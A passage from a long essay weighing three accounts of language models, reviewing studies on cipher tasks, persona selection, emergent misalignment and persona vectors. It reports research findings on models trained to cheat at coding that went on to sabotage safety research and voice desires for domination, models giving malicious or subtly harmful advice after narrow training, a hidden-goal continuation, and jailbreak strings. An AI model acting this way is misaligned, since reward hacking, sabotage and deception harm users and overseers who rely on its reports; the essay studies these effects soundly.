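The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to five models and found broadly the same effects. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3, which decoded some rare shifts well, though its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13. Likely input made little difference on most tasks, but it helped a lot when models had to recall a public figure's birthday, which nobody can work out from a name. The researchers claim only that rare tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them. They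 also note that any system that learns statistically from text might show the same effects. Even so, this is the best evidence for the pattern-finding view, because the researchers predicted the failures from the way the models were made.

### The same tests on newer models

Those models are now old, and in most of the tests they answered without a chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with it. It joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time. But it still did better when the correct answer was likely. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. When every word in a list began with "i",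 which makes sorting harder, o1 was also better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, and it used far more on second letters than on first letters, despite being almost equally accurate.

Later tests are less direct. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B failed on ciphers whose answers were random nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its message but kept questioning the result because it made no sense in English. It then failed to encode a message, even though its intermediate steps were correct. A reasoning model did better in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), where OpenAI's o4-mini far outperformed the larger GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher. Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and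 is rarer in training text than Caesar's cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts with an explicit strategy for shift ciphers helped most on the uncommon shifts, which suggests that some of the older failures came from not applying a general method.

By September 2026 the strongest models had few problems with counting letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered five questions with 80.3% accuracy without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it, and two Claude models made no mistakes either way. Five questions are too few to tell whether common answers are still easier than rare ones. Without reasoning, recent models can still fall back on a stock reply. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks turned off thinking in four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and gave them a version of Opper's car wash question,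 and all four recommended walking in exactly the same words. One blogger's test is weak evidence, but the identical wording looks more like a shared stock reply than four separate attempts to solve the problem.

### Whether finding patterns rules out intelligence

Some defenders of AI accept that language models are predictors but deny that this counts against them. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue that prediction is how intelligence works. Both are executives at Google, which sells such systems. They draw on the hypothesis that brains evolved to predict their surroundings and the effects of their own actions. When you reach for a cup of water, your nervous system predicts where your hand will be, compares this with signals from the arm and corrects the error. Thirst is also a kind of prediction that the body will need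 water. They also point out that we use the word "wing" for both birds and planes because the wings do the same job, although they work differently.

The argument about brains doesn't show that every predictor is intelligent, even if all intelligence involves prediction. The program that counts word pairs clearly isn't intelligent. But the argument does show that saying a system "only" predicts isn't enough to rule out intelligence. That depends on what the system can predict and do. The comparison with wings supports this, though how a wing works still matters to anyone who wants to know when it will fail. A plane, for example, can't land on a branch. How a language model works matters for the same reason, since GPT-4 could undo a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2.

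Farrell and colleagues have a stronger argument, because they name abilities that agents have and large models lack, such as revising a picture of the world as evidence comes in. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika concede part of this. A model can pick up a new word or idea during a conversation, but its weights don't change, so it keeps the word or idea only while the text stays within its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. Present models therefore do revise their picture of the world, but most of what they learn in use is temporary.

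### Systems that learn from reward

Shalizi describes language models as probability models trained to reproduce the distribution of text in the corpus. This describes pretraining fairly, but not reinforcement learning. Suppose only one method solves a certain type of problem, and people use it in 1% of their attempts. A perfect predictor of human text would also use it 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker can strengthen that method until the model uses it almost always, so the model is no longer a summary of what people write. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this shift from only reducing prediction errors to maximising reward may explain much of o1's improvement.

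In a footnote, Shalizi grants that developers can aim for a different distribution from the one in the corpus, and he thinks the possibilities are huge. Farrell and colleagues add that even models with a chain of thought usually start from a dialogue with a human user, so a person still supplies the task. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi also argue that language models are not optimisers, even though an algorithm optimises their weights during training. They cite research in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned.

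The distinction between the training and the finished model is sound. Evolution favoured people who had children, yet many people don't want any. But the distinction doesn't support Shalizi's stronger claim that language models lack even the sort of goal a thermostat has. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Similarly, a coding agent runs the tests, reads which ones failed and changes the program until they pass. The model may have no such goal when it is just completing text, but the model and the loop it runs in together have one.

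### What the view explains about organisations

The pattern-finding view is most useful for understanding what happens when organisations adopt these systems. If a model is a summary, we can ask what it leaves out and who loses as a result. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi compare this with the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago, where standard grades let buyers trade wheat without inspecting it. But the grades were crude, and the owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into the bad to sell all of it at the higher grade. Farmers felt that the owners were stealing from them but had trouble explaining how.

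The essay gives several examples of how language models might have similar effects. The branches of the US military use such different vocabularies that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise them, and a model could translate between them well. But some differences in wording reflect differences in how the branches operate, which a smooth translation could hide. When a government asks the public for comments, a model can summarise the common themes but is likely to miss the rare comment that raises a new problem, although governments ask largely to find such comments. And if senior officials in China use models to assess their subordinates, the subordinates can write their reports to suit the model. These problems can all arise even if the model has no desires, and they would be easy to overlook if you thought of the model as a very clever employee.

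The view is also right that these systems depend heavily on human authors. Researchers with access to a model and its training text can trace particular outputs back to the documents that influenced them. This dependence helps explain why the people who write, rate and select the data so strongly influence what a model is like.

### New mathematics

The view did worse at predicting what the models would be able to do. Several months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Farrell and Shalizi wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the trade-off between common and rare situations limits statistical models on anything genuinely novel. People have recently used AI to solve hundreds of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof was in no training text. The trade-off didn't prevent these results, though it may still exist, since new problems could be harder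 for models than familiar ones, as they are for people.

The proofs are also hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems only appear to reason. Errors matter more in a proof than in an essay, because one false step can ruin the whole argument. If each step in a 1,000-step proof had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Whatever produces a correct proof of that length must either be far more accurate or be able to find and repair mistakes. The mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis may have made some of the repairs, so that proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone. But people are unlikely to have supplied all the reasoning in hundreds of results.

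People who hold this view could reply that they never said large models would be weak. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could, and that if large models could too, he had "no idea what those feats might be". Farrell and colleagues thought that models might help science by connecting ideas from different fields. The new proofs may be connections of this sort, recombining methods that human mathematicians had already published, but much of human mathematics also recombines known methods. If every new proof counts as recombination, it is hard to see what result could count against the view.

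Shalizi also retells how, in January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried out Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems, before their computer had arrived. They wrote the parts of the program on cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who each carried out one part when called on. Together they really did prove the theorems, rather than only seeming to, although the children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, didn't need to understand them. So a system can prove a theorem without any of its parts understanding it.

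The mathematics is no evidence against the narrower claim that a language model has no aims of its own. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude could help find one without wanting anything.

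## The view that AI assistants behave like human characters

People often predict what Claude will do by supposing that it wants things, whether or not it does. For example, they expect it to point out an error in a proof because they suppose it cares about getting things right, and it usually does point out the error. On the human-character view, such predictions work because the network learned from human writing how characters with beliefs and desires behave, and post-training has it write the part of one such character.

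### Predicting a system from its beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. You could work out how current flows through its circuits (the physical stance), which is hopeless in practice. You could follow its program line by line (the design stance), which would take far too long. Or you could suppose that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and ask which move makes sense (the intentional stance). Even without understanding programming, you can then expect the computer to take your queen if you leave it undefended.

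Dennett held that, roughly, a system has beliefs and desires if people can usefully explain its behavior by attributing them to it. He thought such explanations pick out "real patterns" that someone who looked only at the circuits would miss, so beliefs are not just a convenient fiction. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were structures in the head, built from parts that can recombine. On his view, a system could behave as if it had beliefs without having any.

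Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), suggests that some everyday psychological concepts are harder for a system to satisfy than others. Belief and desire are "shallow" concepts, which we apply based on stable behaviour without asking much about the mechanism. Nausea is a "deep" concept because it involves particular bodily machinery. So an assistant might count as believing that Paris is in France, but it would be wrong if it said that it felt sick.

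Someone who takes the intentional stance still has to decide which beliefs and desires to ascribe. This is easy with a chess computer, because its programmers built it to win, but harder with an assistant, whose statements about itself are unreliable evidence. When Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, Claude, which has no body, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

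### From simulators to the persona selection model

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics and the characters it writes to things that exist under those laws. The same laws govern things with goals, such as a fox, and things without them, such as a stone. A base model can likewise continue a sermon, a ransom note or a quarrel between two physicists, so it makes little sense to ask which of these expresses the model's own opinions.

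Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Role play with large language models* (2023), and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start. A chatbot may say that it has done so, but if you regenerate its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it hadn't settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think it hasn't settled on a single character either, since many characters would fit the conversation so far. They recommend using words like "believes" and "wants" for the role the system is playing, much as we do for people in a novel.

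The persona selection model, described by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, is a theory of how post-training narrows the range of characters a model might play. They do not claim that the basic idea is original. In their account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate a huge variety of personas, including real people, fictional heroes and fictional robots, any of which might inform what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is then evidence about the Assistant's character. If the Assistant answers a silly question patiently, patient characters become more probable and rude ones less so. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a prompt with many examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests can get a model to agree to another.

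Proponents of this view say that the Assistant behaves like a human character, but they don't claim that the network producing it is human-like. Similarly, readers can discuss Hamlet's motives without attributing them to the paper he is printed on. Proponents also accept that the Assistant can learn things in post-training that no character in the training text knew, such as the exact format for calling a software tool.

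Some of the evidence for this view comes from odd remarks by AI models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. When someone wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its post-training very probably did not reward an interest in paperclips, but they are the standard example in writing about AI takeover. The characters that models can behave like therefore include machines that people have imagined, as well as people.

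Such remarks are weak evidence for the theory, because a program that only continued familiar text might produce them too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that the word "persona" is also vague, and proposes defining it as the set of traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. By this definition, someone who is formal at work and casual with friends has one persona, provided their values don't change. The theory needs a definition like this to predict how training in one situation affects behaviour in another, and its best evidence comes from such effects.

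### What insecure code suggests about its author

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the Assistant's reply contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. In one, a user building a health app wants to read in insurance details, and the reply uses a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the study that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose.

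According to the persona selection model, training on these examples changes the network's estimate of who the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the candidate characters are malicious. A malicious character puts a flaw into code 50% of the time when nobody has asked for one, and the other characters do so 1% of the time. After one example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is:

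$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flaw}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.0100}{0.0198} \approx 0.505$$

A second example would raise the probability of malice to 98%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, a helpful character would be as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the probability of malice would stay at 2% however many examples there were.

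Developers now make use of this through inoculation prompting, which means changing the training prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts asked it to cheat, it no longer expressed this desire. They compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

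The calculation is too simple, however. After 6,000 examples it would leave no doubt that the Assistant was malicious, yet GPT-4o gave malicious answers only some of the time. It also leaves out the people who write most of the world's insecure code, who mean no harm and don't know any better. Adding them changes the result a good deal:

| Invented type of character | Share before training | Chance of an unrequested flaw | Share after one example |
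|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Careless | 18% | 50% | 89% |
| Competent and well-meaning | 80% | 0.1% | 1% |

More examples would hardly change this, because malicious and careless characters are equally likely to produce them. The Assistant would usually be careless and occasionally malicious, which is closer to what Betley and colleagues found.

But this flexibility is a problem for the theory. If GPT-4o had only become a worse programmer, someone could have assumed that 0.1% of the characters were malicious at the start and counted that result as a success too. The theory does predict the direction of the change. If malicious characters are more likely than the average character to write such code, training on it has to make malice more common, and training on the same kind of code when users asked for it shouldn't. Both turned out to be true, although the explanation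 came after the experiment.

The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. This could explain why training on insecure code led to broader misbehavior, and perhaps even why it did not when users had requested the insecure code, since an obedient assistant would have written that anyway. It doesn't explain as easily another experiment by Betley's group, which Marks and colleagues also describe. After the researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states, which has nothing to do with safety training. In a third experiment, a model trained to talk like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, in which the first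 film is set.

### Traces of characters inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has anything like a character inside it. Interpretability research tries to identify what the internal parts of a network represent and do. A representation here is a pattern of activity that stands for something and affects what the network does.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a simple way to find representations of character traits, which they call persona vectors. To find the vector for evil, you have a model answer the same questions twice, once instructed to be evil and once to be good. The activity in a given layer of the network is a list of thousands of numbers. You average these lists for each set of answers, then subtract the good average from the evil one. In an example with only three numbers, if the averages were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for evil and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) for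 good, the vector would be (0.8, 0, 0.1). Adding the vector to the layer's activity while the model writes makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so.

Marks and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI examined the internal representations of versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training. One representation had become more active, and turning it up or down strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. In pretraining text, the same representation was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. These findings are much better evidence for the theory than the behaviour alone. As the theory predicts, the training seems to have made the Assistant more like a type of character the network had already learned.

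Other work suggests that the representations come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pretraining still steered the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotion in the activity of base models as accurately as in that of post-trained models, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. Another study that Marks and colleagues cite found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies near helpful human professionals along this direction, which also exists in base models. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's usual position, after which it behaved less like an assistant.

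Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. Representations that come from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than new ones from post-training. If so, researchers would mostly find the human-like ones.

### Stories about bees, insults and spreadsheets

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests more directly whether human characters can influence the Assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none involving AIs, in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude and insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, and in none with users who stayed polite. In one conversation, it gave careful advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing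 the breaker after the user insulted it. When all the training stories were harmless, the Assistant gave harmful advice in only 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

The Assistant could also pick up a preference that no character had stated. In another set of stories, an adviser gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints that the adviser dislikes them by describing fingers that pause over the keyboard. The researchers then had the model Kimi-K2.6 choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet task 43% of the time after neutral stories, 16% after stories with advisers who disliked spreadsheets, and 66% after stories with advisers who enjoyed them.

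Characters that resembled the Assistant influenced it most. In one experiment, helpful advisers talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive advisers talked about crows. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The Assistant was also more than twice as likely to copy a quirk from an adviser with a mug from an elite university as from one with a mug from a less prestigious university (49.6% against 21.7%), although nobody had trained it to identify as a graduate of an elite university.

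All this supports the claim that the network represents the Assistant as having a lot in common with certain kinds of people. But it fits poorly with the idea that the Assistant is selected from existing characters. The stories are about other people, so they provide no direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and it is hard to think of an existing character who is helpful and talks about bees when told not to do something. The researchers suggest that the network carries a pattern over from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar. In early tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans. The Assistant may be better described as a composite that keeps acquiring new traits than as a single existing character.

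### Human-like errors of judgement

The human-character view would also gain support if models made the same mistakes as people. One well-studied human weakness is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, the argument "all birds lay eggs, ducks lay eggs, therefore ducks are birds" may seem valid, but the same reasoning would make crocodiles birds. Psychologists call such influences of subject matter on logical reasoning "content effects".

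Another example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which ones they have to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but only about one person in ten gets this right. Most people do much better on a version with the same logic, in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age and each card shows a person's drink or age.

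In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave these kinds of problems to several models and human participants. Both reasoned more accurately when the subject matter supported the logic. However, the largest models did much better than the participants on Wason's puzzle, and made different kinds of mistakes.

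These results favour the human-character view over the pattern-finding view less than they might seem to. GPT-4 was better at decoding ciphers when the answer was a likely sentence, and "ducks are birds" is likelier than "crocodiles are birds". A system that leans towards probable text would show content effects without simulating anybody. People may lean towards believable conclusions for a similar reason, in which case the likeness would be real but have little to do with characters.

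Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to reproduce human judgement with Centaur, a model they presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and tasks where people learn by trial and error. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the models psychologists had designed for that type of task. Its predictions also held up when the researchers changed the story around a game from spaceships to magic carpets.

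Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with a request to choose option A. A person would have chosen A, but Centaur often still picked what people had picked in the original task. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers without needing to follow the question.

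Centaur predicts people's choices impressively well, so it may be useful to psychologists however it works internally. But its developers trained it to imitate people in experiments, so its success is weak evidence about assistants, which get no such training. Its failures also suggest that it resembles people less in situations that differ even slightly from its training, which is a reason for caution when testing a drug advert or a tax form on simulated people.

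### What might be behind the character

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas explain an important part of how assistants behave, but not that they explain everything. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that a popular cartoon shows wearing a smiley-face mask. The network would have its own goals and play the Assistant only as long as that served them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system running a simulation with the Assistant in it. The network would then have no goals, and any goals the system pursued would be the Assistant's.

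In between, the network might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose the network can simulate Alice, who knows what has happened up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Both would give users a false impression, but in the second case neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so studying the two characters might not reveal any dishonesty.

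When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting that marks it as a user's message, the model treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file. Base models do the same kind of thing. This counts against the strongest version of the shoggoth view, in which the model has its own goals, because such a model would not obviously stop pursuing them when the formatting changed.

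The coin-flip test counts against the other extreme. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, a task Claude likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it doesn't like. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model gave a substantially higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task. Its base model gave that result a probability of about 50% in most cases.

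A pure simulator should have given even odds, because a coin flip doesn't depend on what Claude prefers, and the words were the user's, not the Assistant's. So post-training changed more than what the network writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues list several explanations. The network might have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits might carry over into everything the network writes, or the network might have learned to tell stories in which things go well for the Assistant. I would expect the second to be the least worrying, but all three can produce the same 88%, so we can't tell from that figure which is correct.

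Shevlin raises a more philosophical objection to treating assistants as only role play. An actor's character is coherent because the actor has a mind and can work out what the character would do. If nothing in a language model has beliefs or goals, it is unclear why its character is coherent. One answer is that the model combines familiar pieces, as in the Surrealists' game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a corner of it. Shevlin thinks this describes base models well, but not an assistant that keeps a stable personality, takes in new information and works with other agents. Shevlin proposes that assistants may be minimal agents, with states that partly resemble beliefs and desires. These states would guide action, for example, but would not last beyond a conversation.

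The comparison with acting is also weak because a network that plays a helpful assistant really does help, whereas an actor who plays a surgeon can't remove anyone's appendix. *role playing vs self modelling* makes this point by comparing the Assistant with John F. Kennedy. A model can play either, but if it plays Kennedy, it will soon encounter facts that contradict the role. If it plays the Assistant, it really does have users with questions and tools that run its code. The Assistant role is therefore also a fairly accurate description of the system's situation, which makes it stable in a way that other roles are not.

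### Mistakes that no person would make

Language models have made some errors that are hard to imagine a human character making. Models that could do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its chain of thought that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Certain near-gibberish strings that nobody would find persuasive can get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

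Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the network rather than the character. A character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C because the author wanted the character to be wrong, or because the author didn't know any better. In either case, the author could still be trying to write a believable person. Similarly, a network that can't count the letters in a word can't write a character who can. Marks and colleagues suspect that Claude's answer about 3 + 5 came from combining two incompatible ideas about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to questions that look like tricks. They compare the gibberish strings to getting the author drunk.

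This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If human-like behaviour is attributed to the character and everything else to bad writing, no behaviour could count against the theory. One testable consequence is that errors caused by a lack of ability should disappear as networks improve. This has largely happened with counting letters, which the strongest models of 2026 seldom get wrong. A very capable model would be strong evidence against the theory if it consistently and skilfully pursued something that no person or fictional machine in its training text would pursue, because bad writing could not explain the skill.

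### Heavier reinforcement learning

The theory is most plausible if post-training mostly brings out what models learned in pretraining. The evidence for this is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn types of encryption that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled behaviour without any characters to draw on, since programs have learned to play superhuman chess without human examples.

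Still, there is good reason to expect assistants to keep behaving like characters. Pretraining gives the network a flexible ability to simulate someone pursuing a goal, and further training can probably adapt that ability more easily than it can build a separate way of pursuing goals. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into bat wings and whale flippers. They expect the theory to become less reliable if developers train systems for work that no human character does, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, and their impression is that the theory didn't become noticeably worse at predicting what assistants do, but they are uncertain whether this will continue.

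The post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory that AI assistants behave like human characters is incomplete and will remain so, and that relying on it to make superintelligence safe is risky. The Assistant character may also come to resemble other AI assistants more than it resembles people, because new models learn from text about earlier AI systems and developers can add stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data.

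The comparison with forelimbs also offers limited reassurance, because an inherited structure can take on a new function. An anatomist can match the bones in a whale's flipper to those in a land animal's front leg, but the whale can't walk on it. Similarly, an assistant could keep representations it inherited from human characters while reinforcement learning changed what it used them for.

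## The view that AI is an alien kind of mind

People who hold the alien-mind view can accept that an assistant usually behaves like a helpful person. They doubt that we can predict from this how it will behave in situations unlike its training, because the process that produced it was so unlike the one that produced humans. The view is older than language models, and its first defenders were thinking about machines that nobody had built yet. Some of their arguments apply to today's systems better than others.

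### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to Yampolskiy (2014) in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman thought this space had many gaps, and he rejected both a simple division between things with and without minds and a smooth scale between the two. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do, then explain the differences by how the systems work. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) writes that the space would include the animals that have lived on earth, any extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

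In a book chapter he drafted, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues against predicting machines by imagining ourselves in their place. This works well on people because evolution gave them the same basic mental equipment, including emotions such as fear and disgust, though they differ in details. Complex biological machinery needs many genes. If an organ needed ten genes, and each was present independently in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. Evolution can therefore build complex organs only from genes that nearly every member of the species already has. No such process makes AI systems resemble us, or even each other. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs could differ more than a person and a petunia, whose cells share some molecular machinery.

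People find it hard to keep in mind that a nonhuman mind may not work like their own. Yudkowsky's example is the old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Yudkowsky also describes a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they tended to describe Uncomp as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. They made the same mistake even more often about God, although they had said they believed God could be everywhere at once.

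Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, places all humans in a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion different minds. A single exception makes a claim about all of them false, so we should distrust any sentence that begins "every intelligent machine would". This applies equally to the claims that every such machine would be kind and that every such machine would want power. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes that the answer to most questions about what AI will do depends on the AI's design.

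The argument is flawed because a small share of the possible minds needn't mean a small probability. Most possible sequences of twenty words are gibberish, but someone asked to write twenty words will probably write a sentence. Similarly, a particular kind of training could usually produce human-like minds even if they are a tiny part of the space. It also isn't clear what "a tiny part" means here. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many possible minds by taking one with a favourite number, copying it, and adding one to the number, again and again. But the same procedure would produce infinitely many human-like minds if it started with a simulated human whose memory can grow.

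Phil Goetz, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but objected to the petunia example. He argued that sharing parts with a petunia doesn't show that we resemble it in any way that matters, just as sharing the word "the" with an English restaurant menu doesn't make *Hamlet* more like the menu than like a Russian play.

A more modest claim still holds, which is that knowing something is an AI tells you very little about it until you know how people made it. Yudkowsky made a similar point with bridges. Nobody needs to predict whether an arbitrary structure would carry a 30-ton vehicle, because engineers can choose a design they understand. He feared that AI developers would instead accumulate working methods without deeply understanding the whole system, and would still believe it would be friendly.

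### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. According to the thesis, knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't tell you what it wants, so a highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of turning everything into paperclips.

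The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A fly can't want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it can't represent one, and a mind whose strongest wish was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what could exist, and doesn't imply that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely or equally easy to build.

Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that certain goals are wrong or senseless and drop them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as much as anyone does, except that he doesn't mind pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, even if the man was good at planning how to satisfy it. If Parfit was right, perhaps a fully rational machine could not devote itself to making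 paperclips.

Bostrom avoids this objection by defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) stresses how much depends on that definition, since people usually expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence. You could say that Bostrom has made the thesis true by definition, but the skills he picked are the ones that would make a machine powerful. People would still need to stop a paperclip machine with those skills, even if they decided that its senseless goal meant it wasn't truly intelligent.

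A different objection is that the orthogonality thesis tells us little about the systems people actually build. A language model gets many of its abilities from text about people's purposes, so its abilities and whatever goals it has develop together, and developers don't choose them separately. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the thesis to predict that AI will have strange goals. It doesn't affect the thesis itself, which rules out only the inference that a machine will have good goals because it is intelligent. Bostrom's separate claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

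### Ghosts and exotic minds

Newer versions of the view start from how developers train language models. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) responds to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who thinks AI should learn from its own experience, as an animal does. Sutton said that if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost done. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and it couldn't learn this by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already developed most of this ability and stored it in DNA. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a model on a great many internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He thinks the result is less like an animal than like a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled from what people have written.

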